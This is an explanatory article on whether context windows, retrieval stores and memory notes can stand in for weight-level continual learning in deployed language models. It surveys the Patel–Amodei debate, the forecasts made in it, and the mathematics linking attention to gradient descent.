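# Long context, retrieval and memory features as substitutes for continual learning

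## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn?

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience, like the improvement a person makes over a career. Developers train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for weeks or months and then release them in a fixed state. Anything a model learns after that has to be stored outside its weights, the numbers set during training. It can be kept in the text the model is given, in a searchable collection of documents, or in notes that the model rereads. Researchers disagree about how far these three methods can replace learning that changes the model itself.

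Suppose an editor at a publishing house asks an assistant to tidy a chapter and to follow the house style of spelling out whole numbers up to ten, except before a unit of measurement ("seven chapters", but "7 kg"). The assistant does so for the rest of the afternoon. Whether it follows the rule after that depends on where a person or a piece of software has stored it.

### Weights, and why developers freeze them

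A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to continue a piece of text. The text comes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) illustrates training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model guesses more or less at random. Training then shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The model keeps only this small change from each sentence, and its guesses improve over millions of sentences.

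The first and longest stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the model processes billions or trillions of examples in this stage, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, on a narrower set of data or with rewards for good answers, and changes the weights again. The assistant learned through this training that publishers have conventions about numbers. Its training data probably included dozens of style guides, but not this editor's.

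Developers stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. One reason to freeze the weights before evaluation is that test results hold only for the model that was tested. *What is continual learning ...?* (2026), part of a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, adds a more practical reason. Nobody knows the correct training signal for much of the work a deployed model does, and training on everything indiscriminately can damage old abilities as easily as it adds new ones. Severe loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting.

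Developers can replace a deployed model's frozen weights by collecting feedback, fine-tuning a new version, testing it and swapping it in. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrained its Composer model on users' reactions and shipped a new version as often as every five hours. Each version had to pass tests before release, and the new weights went to users in general; the company was still only exploring versions for particular organisations. In such a process, one customer's style rule would be a faint signal among billions of tokens.

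### The context window, and why a session leaves nothing behind

A model can take into account only a limited stretch of tokens at a time, called its context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares the window to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens on current models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The window has to hold the user's messages, attached documents, instructions that the product adds without showing the user, and the model's own replies. If the model is an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop, takes actions with tools and sees the results, the window also has to hold those results.

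After the editor states the rule, the assistant begins to write "seven" because the rule is now part of the text from which the model computes each next token. The model's weights have not changed. Learning of this kind is called in-context learning. One statement of the rule can be enough, whereas training needs a great many examples. In-context learning is therefore more sample-efficient, meaning that it produces more improvement per example.

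The assistant appears to remember the rule from one message to the next because the harness sends the earlier messages again with each new one. The harness is the software that runs the model, fills its context and gives it tools. It has to resend the messages because each request to a model is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's developer documentation. Providers can store the intermediate results for every token in the context, called a KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Storing them doesn't change the model's weights.

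A session is one continuous run of this kind. When it ends, the context is lost unless something saves it. The provider may well keep a record. OpenAI, for example, saves responses to developers' requests for 30 days by default, and it may use conversations with ChatGPT to train later models if the user has not opted out. But the next session does not use that record. It starts with the same weights and none of the old conversation, so the editor who opens a new chat on Monday may well find "7 chapters" again.

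A rule can also disappear before the session ends. When the context window is nearly full, the harness can have the model summarize the conversation, then replace the conversation with the summary. Anthropic acknowledges that this process, called compaction, may drop details. A remark about numerals made three hours earlier is the kind of detail that gets lost.

### Four places for one rule

| Where the rule sits | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
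|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The editor, and the model during this session | Until the session ends or compaction drops it | The editor, in this session |
| A note that the model rereads | Anyone with access to the file | Until someone edits or deletes it | One person, a team or a whole organisation, depending on where the file is |
| A searchable store | Anyone with access to the store | Until someone removes the document | Users of any assistant connected to the store, whenever a search finds the passage |
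| The weights | Nobody directly; it shows only in behaviour | Until later training overwrites it or the developer retires the version | Everyone who uses that version of the model |

The simplest way to carry information past the end of a session is to write a note. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, the software puts the note into the context of a new conversation before the user's first message. Text carried from one session to a later one in this way is written memory. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people can write these files themselves, and Claude can also take notes on their corrections. A file can apply to one person, everybody on a project or every user in an organisation, so moving the editor's rule to a different folder can make it apply to the whole house. The note enters the context as ordinary text,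 so the model is not guaranteed to follow it, but does so about as reliably as it follows other instructions.

A retrieval store, a searchable collection outside the model, makes more sense when the house style is a 300-page manual. OpenAI's can search by meaning, so it may find the right passage even if the query shares few or no words with it. The passage then enters the context and works like any other text there. But the model may not search at all, because OpenAI's file search runs when the model calls it, and "7 chapters" in a manuscript is not an obvious sign that there is a rule to look up.

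To get the rule into the weights, a developer would fine-tune the model on many examples of correctly styled text. The model could then write "seven chapters" without a reminder in its context. But one editor's afternoon of work supplies far too few examples. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that the products that do learn from use have all had to learn the same thing from millions of users. A change to a shared model would also reach rival publishers with the opposite rule, so the publishing house would need its own tuned copy. Finally, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a bad document can be deleted from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights.

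### Two definitions of continual learning

Whether a note or a store counts as continual learning depends on the definition. In machine learning, the term originally referred to a research problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data, meaning data whose character changes over time. *Continual Learning*, a 2018 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, listed some stricter requirements, including that the system have a bounded size and no direct access to past experience beyond a limited amount that it remembers. An archive that grows indefinitely and that the model can search at will would not meet these requirements.

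Under the narrow definition in today's debate, a deployed model learns only when its weights change. Patel takes continual learning to mean "the model's weights getting updated from deployment". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also limits the term to weight updates and explicitly excludes retrieval and memory features. However, its opening description, a model that updates its behaviour over time without retraining from scratch, would seem to include a model that keeps notes in a file.

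On the broad definition, which the LessWrong sequence uses, an agent is a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", whether to its weights, context, memory bank, harness or tools. An assistant that wrote itself a small script to flag wrongly styled numbers, and kept the script, would qualify. Persistence is a matter of degree, in that a lesson has to last as long as it is useful. A session that ran for months would therefore count even if somebody erased it at the end. The research group Epoch AI also leaves the mechanism open, because it is interested in whether models can keep acting on new information they encounter in context.

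So part of the dispute is over what "learning" means. Patel lists the lack of continual learning among the possible deficits of current models, while the LessWrong sequence describes existing note files as early forms of continual learning. The two could still agree on every fact about the editor's note: it survives the weekend, changes what the assistant writes, and leaves the weights unchanged.

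Agreeing on a definition would not settle the rest of the dispute, which is about what models can do. Patel doubts that a model can build up new skills by passing itself notes. He compares this to a saxophone class in which each beginner tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the page to the next beginner. He also sets out the opposing view that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold those six months in its context window and never need new weights. Even people with similar definitions disagree. The LessWrong sequence, which uses a broad definition, argues that some parts of effective continual learning probably need weight updates, because models cope badly with a lot of interrelated complexity in context. Epoch AI uses a similar definition but is more hopeful about very long contexts. Another approach, consolidation, combines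 context and weight updates. Developers train a model to behave without a given context as it did with that context. This moves what the model learned in context into its weights, which is roughly what Patel expects to happen.

### Five tests for a substitute

The editor wants an assistant that gets better at the job and stays better, however learning is defined. Some people think the lack of this ability is the main thing holding AI back. A substitute for learning in the weights would have to pass five tests.

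1. The lesson outlasts the session. On Monday, in a new conversation, the assistant still writes "seven chapters". The bare conversation fails here.

2. The assistant applies the lesson in new cases where it fits, and leaves it alone where it does not. The editor said nothing about quotations, which should keep their original numerals, or about "page 7". Storing her sentence word for word does not settle such cases. The LessWrong sequence treats this as one of the hard parts of learning from experience, because it takes an understanding of the conditions under which an insight is worth using.

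3. There is room for months of experience. One style rule takes a couple of dozen tokens, but six months of manuscripts, corrections and complaints from authors take a great deal more. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work if text and audio capture enough of it, and that eight months of screen recordings would need 10 billion. Today's largest Claude window holds one million.

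4. New lessons do not spoil old ones. People usually raise this against weight updates, since neural networks, as van de Ven and colleagues put it, tend to forget quickly and drastically when they learn something new. Text has a milder version of the same fault. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions, and that it follows long instruction files less consistently. If the editor later adds that tables always take numerals, her running text should not change. Some loss is tolerable; one reader of the LessWrong post objected that human skills go rusty too.

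5. Skill improves as well as recall. An assistant could recite the whole house manual and still be a poor editor. The LessWrong sequence likens the retrieval of an agent's past experiences to human episodic memory, which brings back particular events, whereas people's skills depend on changes in the synapses, for which the nearest counterpart in a model is a change in the weights. The analogy cannot show that notes are unable to produce skill. A trial could: give the assistant a fresh manuscript in its sixth month and see whether it edits better than it did in its first, on points that none of its notes mention.

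## Why is continual learning called the main bottleneck, and who disagrees?

In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would arrive later than many of his podcast guests expected. He argued that language models do not get better at a job by doing it. Much of the debate since then has been a reply to that essay.

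### Patel's argument

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models for his podcast. He wanted the tools to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, find clips worth posting and help him draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though short tasks with text as both input and output ought to suit a language model very well.

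A new employee might start out no better than a model, but improves with practice. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies, and that raw intelligence matters less. A model starts its hundredth transcript with the same abilities as its first, and the user can do little about it except write better instructions.

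The essay contains an earlier version of Patel's saxophone comparison, in which a teacher writes the instructions. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In the comparison, the teacher sends the child away at her first mistake and writes instructions for the next child, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. After each failure the teacher only improves the instructions for the next child, and Patel thinks they would never be good enough.

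Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it practises a task and gets rewards for good results, but somebody has to build a practice environment for each part of the job. Patel's human editors became very good without one, by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

He grants that models learn within a session. When he drafts an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he shows it his rewrites. That improvement is lost when the session ends. Compacting the session into a summary did not solve the problem for him. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the relevant experience is text.

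Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even if AI progress stalled, he expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because doing so was so valuable and the data was easy enough to collect. Patel thought that in that case less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He expected dramatic change once AI could learn this way, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job at once.

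Patel sharpened the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for environments in which models could practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the difficulty, which is that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, every job contains hundreds of such judgements, and nobody will build a training pipeline for each. He accepted that it makes sense to train common skills once for everyone, but thought people underrated how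 much of a job is specific to one company. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

### Others who see a basic gap

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agreed with Patel on the podcast in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. One chapter in Patel's published interview is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment".

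Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more radical objection. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Patel paraphrased what Sutton had told him the year before, cautioning that Sutton might put it differently. By Patel's account, Sutton argued that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special environments to learn PowerPoint, and that needing them suggests developers are scaling up the wrong thing.

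In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says he dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because all learning is continual, and only recent AI has made the adjective necessary. He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. If that is right, no amount of training before release can be enough. Sutton is less worried about catastrophic forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and Javed worked on.

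*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the gap. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, following a theory of human intelligence based on a century of mental testing, and each ability is worth 10% of the total score. One of them is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in, consolidate and keep new information from recent experience. Sample tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored 0% on long-term memory storage.

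Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning strengths that compensate for a weakness elsewhere. A developer can load an entire codebase into the context window, but the researchers consider this expensive and inefficient, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They think retrieval, which fetches facts from a database, hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. In their judgement, even a system with an overall score of 90% would have a form of amnesia if it scored zero on this type of memory.

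However, the zero is partly a result of the test rules. The memory tests do not allow external tools, and a model with frozen weights has nowhere else to store information between sessions. The score therefore describes only the model, and someone who counts a note file as memory has no reason to accept it as a measure of the whole product. Hendrycks and colleagues' website also lists no scores for models newer than GPT-5.

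### Can models do without it?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Patel the most detailed reply. He agreed it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no human sees trillions of words, but he guessed that this doesn't matter. A human brain starts with structure from evolution, whereas a model starts from random numbers. Amodei therefore places training somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

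Amodei said Anthropic does not use practice environments to teach every skill one by one. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor trained on text from across the internet and began to generalise. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen. It continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as the range of tasks widens.

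On this view, knowledge far broader than any employee's and a long context window can together replace most learning on the job. Amodei equates a million tokens with days of human learning, because a million words would take him days or weeks to read. Epoch AI's estimate of about 40 million tokens for several months of work implies a similar rate, which means a million-token window falls far short of six months. Amodei called in-context learning a little weaker and more short-term than human learning. He thought that broad knowledge and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure, and that they were certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue.

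Anthropic was still working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One approach was to make contexts longer, which he considered an engineering problem. Asked when AI could do the video editor's job, he guessed one to three years, at about even odds. The AI editor would look through Patel's old interviews and edit history, read what the audience had written and ask the staff questions. Amodei thought the obstacle was that models could not yet use a computer reliably enough. Patel answered that his transcript tasks needed no computer use, yet he was still hiring people to do them.

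Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had already gone further in August 2025, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He considers existing systems to be AGI, so for him the only question is whether the lack of continual learning slows progress, and he thinks it does not. He argues that more scaling will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn, and that continual learning in Patel's sense will come eventually, as a new type of AI rather than an improvement to systems built on language models.

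### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's June essay. He too expected dramatic change around 2032 and doubted that existing models could automate most white-collar work. But he denied that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn. In a reply reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, his best guess was that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He thought a model could do the same, using feedback from colleagues and its own judgement of the results. It would currently do so less well because it is worse at judging its own work, especially once it is training to satisfy that judgement, and because it learns less from each example. Greenblatt saw both shortcomings as matters of degree that were already shrinking.

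He also thought other weaknesses mattered more for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match what a human programmer did in three hours, which he blamed on poor agency and confusion. For Patel's podcast tasks, he suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough if someone offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. He argued that if a model could learn as efficiently as the best humans, using about the same computation, existing hardware would produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. So he expected AI to make up for inefficient learning with more data, more computation and lessons shared among all copies, and to automate AI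 research before it matched the best human learners.

Mowshowitz challenged the saxophone analogy. He pointed out that a user can give a model hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens of notes at once, along with tools, programs and further material to look up. The user can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as they like. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone. For the essay-writing model, he suggested supplying a set of earlier corrections at the start. He also suggested recording the reason for an optimisation in a code comment, where Claude would see it before removing anything, though he did not know whether this worked yet. More broadly, he argued that companies train some employees for years before making a profit on them, and that hardly anyone had put that much effort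 into teaching a model one job.

### How soon could the gap close?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted that the gap was real and disagreed with Patel mainly about when it would close. He expected AI to take over most programming at AI companies, which would speed up the search for better algorithms. An innovation that seemed likely to come in 2032 might then arrive in 2028. In his scenario, developers fine-tune their models on experience from real work, first weekly and then daily, and later find a more elegant method.

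In a December essay, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to build that ability. A reader commented that the automated researcher would only have to speed up ordinary research, doing 5 to 15 years of work in one to three.

Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, was more optimistic than any of them, according to Transformer. The forecasts are for somewhat different achievements, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

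| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Flexible learning on the job | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Human-like learning in any white-collar job | Even odds by 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | During 2026 |
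| Amodei | February 2026 | An AI video editor as good as a human after six months | About even odds within one to three years |

### The argument over code

Amodei's best evidence was programming. He told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that users of Claude Code seldom complained that it had not spent a year at their company. Patel replied that programming was a special case because a codebase works as an external memory, in which much of what a newcomer needs is already written down. He did not know how many other jobs had anything like it.

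Amodei took this as support for his own view. If reading the codebase gives a model what a human programmer needs six months to learn, he argued, then the model has done six months of learning in its context window. Patel did not dispute this directly, but questioned whether the tools made programmers more productive at all, citing a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains within Anthropic were unmistakable, and put the overall speed-up at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

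The speed-up has since become easier to see. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, largely because of AI. That result covers work with clear goals at a software company, so it doesn't show how much a video editor could learn from files.

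### Patel's position in 2026

By the middle of 2026 Patel presented the case for long contexts quite fairly, but he still rejected it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he argued that models improve quickly only where they can practise the same task thousands of times in parallel. Coding problems allow this because they can be copied and reset. A model has to learn election campaigns or court cases from a small amount of real experience, because they can't be reset and their results may take months or years to arrive. He doubted that practice on resettable tasks would enable a model to advise Lyndon Johnson in the 1948 Senate race better than Johnson could advise himself.

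He also thought it wasteful that models learn almost nothing from being run for users, which takes between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing power. He did not think that keeping everything in context resembled human learning, because people compress their experience. He mentioned rare people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. Even so, his timetable had shortened, and he now described a model at the end of 2027 that would work beside a person for a week and then, if the person approved, train the week's lessons into its weights.

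In August, he returned to the saxophone example in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. This time the beginners write the notes for one another, as AI agents do in files that they pass from session to session. He argued that even an endless line of students could not write a text that would let the next beginner play well at the first attempt.

Patel later changed his forecast, but not his view of the gap. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this would take most of a decade. Progress in mathematics had persuaded him, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argued that AI research resembles this sort of mathematics because researchers can measure whether an idea works, and because persistence and wide knowledge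 help a lot. Automating AI research, he argued, would compress years of progress into one. This is close to the route he had found implausible in December 2025.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that he has spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He says OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He now expects models that cannot learn his editor's job to help invent models that can.

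Kokotajlo's dates had moved forward too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, he expected superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) in 2027. His opponent, Ege Erdil, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

### The facts in dispute

- How much of an experienced worker's knowledge could anyone write down? Patel thinks that a text summary loses too much outside software. Amodei expects a model to find most of what it needs in records, and to ask people for the rest.

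- Can broad training teach a model to learn an unfamiliar job within one long context? Amodei expects training to generalise in this way. Patel calls it an open empirical question, and doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for months of work.

- When a model does a job badly, is the cause a failure to learn that job? Greenblatt thought that general weakness was usually to blame. If so, better models should close most of the gap even with frozen weights.

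- Can existing training methods become efficient enough to learn from one person's work? Greenblatt sees steady improvement, while Sutton thinks that developers are scaling the wrong kind of system.

- Can AI researchers that lack human-like learning discover how to build it? Kokotajlo has thought so since at least 2025, and Patel now does too.

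## How does a model learn from its context?

Amodei's view that long contexts can replace most learning on the job depends on how much a model can learn from text while its weights stay fixed. Researchers know exactly which calculations the model performs, but they disagree about whether these amount to the kind of learning that happens in training.

### Queries, keys and values

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation is attention. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. As Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, it multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training to produce the token's query, key and value. The KV cache stores the keys and values of every token the model has processed so far.

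To process a new token, the model compares the token's query with every stored key. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, which is higher for a better match. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and exaggerates the differences between them. Scores of 3 and 1, for example, become shares of 88% and 12%. The model then multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results.

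When the assistant is about to write how many chapters a book has, its query can match keys that came from the editor's instruction. The values for those keys then make "seven" more likely than "7". A real model repeats this over many layers, each with several attention operations, called heads, running side by side. The ordinary network layers between these attention layers process each token separately, so earlier text can affect a later token only through attention. This applies to a retrieved passage or a note from last week as well as to the conversation itself.

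### Attention as temporary weights

Without the softmax, the output of attention for a query q is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The right-hand side regroups the same sum so that the bracket doesn't contain the query. Each term in the bracket is a table of the products of every entry of a value with every entry of its key, and the model can add up these tables as it processes the text. The total is a matrix that turns any query into an output, as a layer of weights does with its input. But this matrix starts at zero with each new text and changes with every token.

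Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from a normalising step, to a design Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s. In that design, a network with "slow" weights learns by ordinary training to write the "fast" weights of another. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also uses the term "fast weights" for what attention builds while a model reads.

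Standard transformers keep the softmax, which rules out the regrouping, so they have to store every key and value separately. This store grows with every token, but it lets the model pick out one item among a great many. Schlag and colleagues point out that a matrix of fixed size, by contrast, fills up. If each key has 100 entries, at most 100 keys can be entirely distinct, and after that the stored values begin to blend.

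### One step of gradient descent

Temporary weights can store text, and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that these weights can also hold the result of learning from examples.

Take a very simple learning problem, which is to find a number w such that w times x gives y. Ordinary training might start with w = 0 and measure the error on the examples as

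½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient, or the rate at which the error changes as w changes, is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 this comes to −Σ yᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, moves w against the gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. After one step, w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Now suppose attention without softmax processes the same examples. Each example's key is its input xᵢ, its value is its answer yᵢ, and the query is the new input x. Attention multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the model also scales the output by η, the result is the same formula.

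The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) both follow the rule y = 2x. With η = 0.2 and a new input of 3, the two calculations go like this:

| | Gradient step | Attention without softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Example (1, 2) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 |
| Example (2, 4) | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × (2 × 3) = 24 |
| Sum | 10 | 30 |
| Multiplied by 0.2 | Slope of 2 | Prediction of 6 |
| Prediction at x = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |

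The gradient step stores the slope of 2 as a new weight. In the attention calculation, the slope exists only as a sum over the examples in the context.

The learning rate of 0.2 works perfectly for these two examples, but not for others. The examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, yet with η = 0.2 they produce a slope of 8 and a prediction of 24. In a transformer, training sets the learning rate, and the user cannot adjust it to fit the problem.

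### What small models learn to do

The construction shows that attention can carry out a gradient step. To test whether training would produce this behavior, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax on a stream of random regression problems, most with ten examples each. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's predictions got worse in the same way as those of gradient descent.

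Networks with several layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent, with an extra correction that made them perform better than plain gradient descent. In another test, inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, which is closer to ordinary text. A two-layer network learned to join each input with its answer in the first layer and take the gradient step in the second.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extended the mathematics to contexts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores, which is closer to learning on the job. It showed that attention can imitate a basic form of reinforcement learning in such contexts, although the match is exact only under simplified conditions.

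Even for linear regression, deeper networks may not learn from their context by gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their gradient descent account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

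### The dispute over real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a transformer's ability to imitate gradient descent does not show that language models do so. The small models were trained and tested on regression problems, whereas language models train on text that nobody has arranged into exercises. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real model has far fewer zeros.

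The order of the examples also affects LLaMA-7B's predictions, although swapping the two examples in the table would not change the sum. When Shen and colleagues showed the model eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably. They varied more than those of versions fine-tuned on the same items, even with training methods for which order makes some difference. Fine-tuning and in-context examples also changed the model's ranking of likely next words in different ways.

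These results are good evidence that showing a language model some examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning it on them. They are weaker evidence against a gradient-like procedure inside the model, because Shen and colleagues could not search every possible part of it and fine-tuned only the whole model or a few plausible parts. Sensitivity to the order of examples does not settle the question either. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, the construction becomes online gradient descent when each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in a language model. Online gradient descent updates after each example, so order can affect its result. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, says it is still debated whether each layer performs one gradient step.

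Another possibility is that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it already knows. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports experiments compatible with this. The researchers disabled selected attention heads in language models by replacing their output with an average. In-context learning depended mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task, and less on heads that find and copy earlier patterns. If recognition explains most of the effect, the assistant picks up the editor's rule easily because its training included many similar rules. A convention unlike any in its training would be a much better test of learning.

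### An exact equivalence, and its limits

A later result applies to standard attention, softmax included. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered the ordinary network layer that follows attention, which begins by multiplying attention's output by a weight matrix W. Suppose the context changes that output from a to b. A change in the weights could have the same effect, provided that (W + ΔW)a = Wb. With single numbers, if W is 3 and the context raises the output from 2 to 4, the product rises from 6 to 12. A weight of 6 and an output of 2 would also give 12. For whole matrices, the smallest change that works is

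ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that one column and one row of numbers determine all its entries. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to current designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. They removed a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot, and changed the weights to compensate. The altered model reproduced the original's output almost perfectly.

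However, a model never calculates this change when it reads a prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues had to run the model with the full context to find the change, and then compute a new one for every token. The equivalence holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also express the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written that way. The proof therefore justifies calling the effect of context a temporary change of weights, but it doesn't show that the change is an improvement. For evidence of improvement, Dherin and colleagues relied on experiments with linear regression, in which the implied changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning did.

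Dherin and colleagues also tried to replace the token-by-token weight changes with a single fixed one. In a one-layer model trained on regression, the fixed change worked better on new queries the more queries it was fitted to, up to 100. It was still an approximation, and they concluded that in general no single weight change can represent a context exactly.

### How training limits what a model can learn in context

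Whichever description is right, the model acquires its procedure for learning from context through training. Irie and Gershman argue that this makes in-context learning much less mysterious than people often suggest. In training, a model predicts a token, then receives the correct token as its next input and makes another prediction. Text therefore gives it repeated practice in using earlier feedback to make later predictions. In-context learning doesn't require a transformer or language, either. They point out that by 2001 researchers had trained an older type of network to do regression in context.

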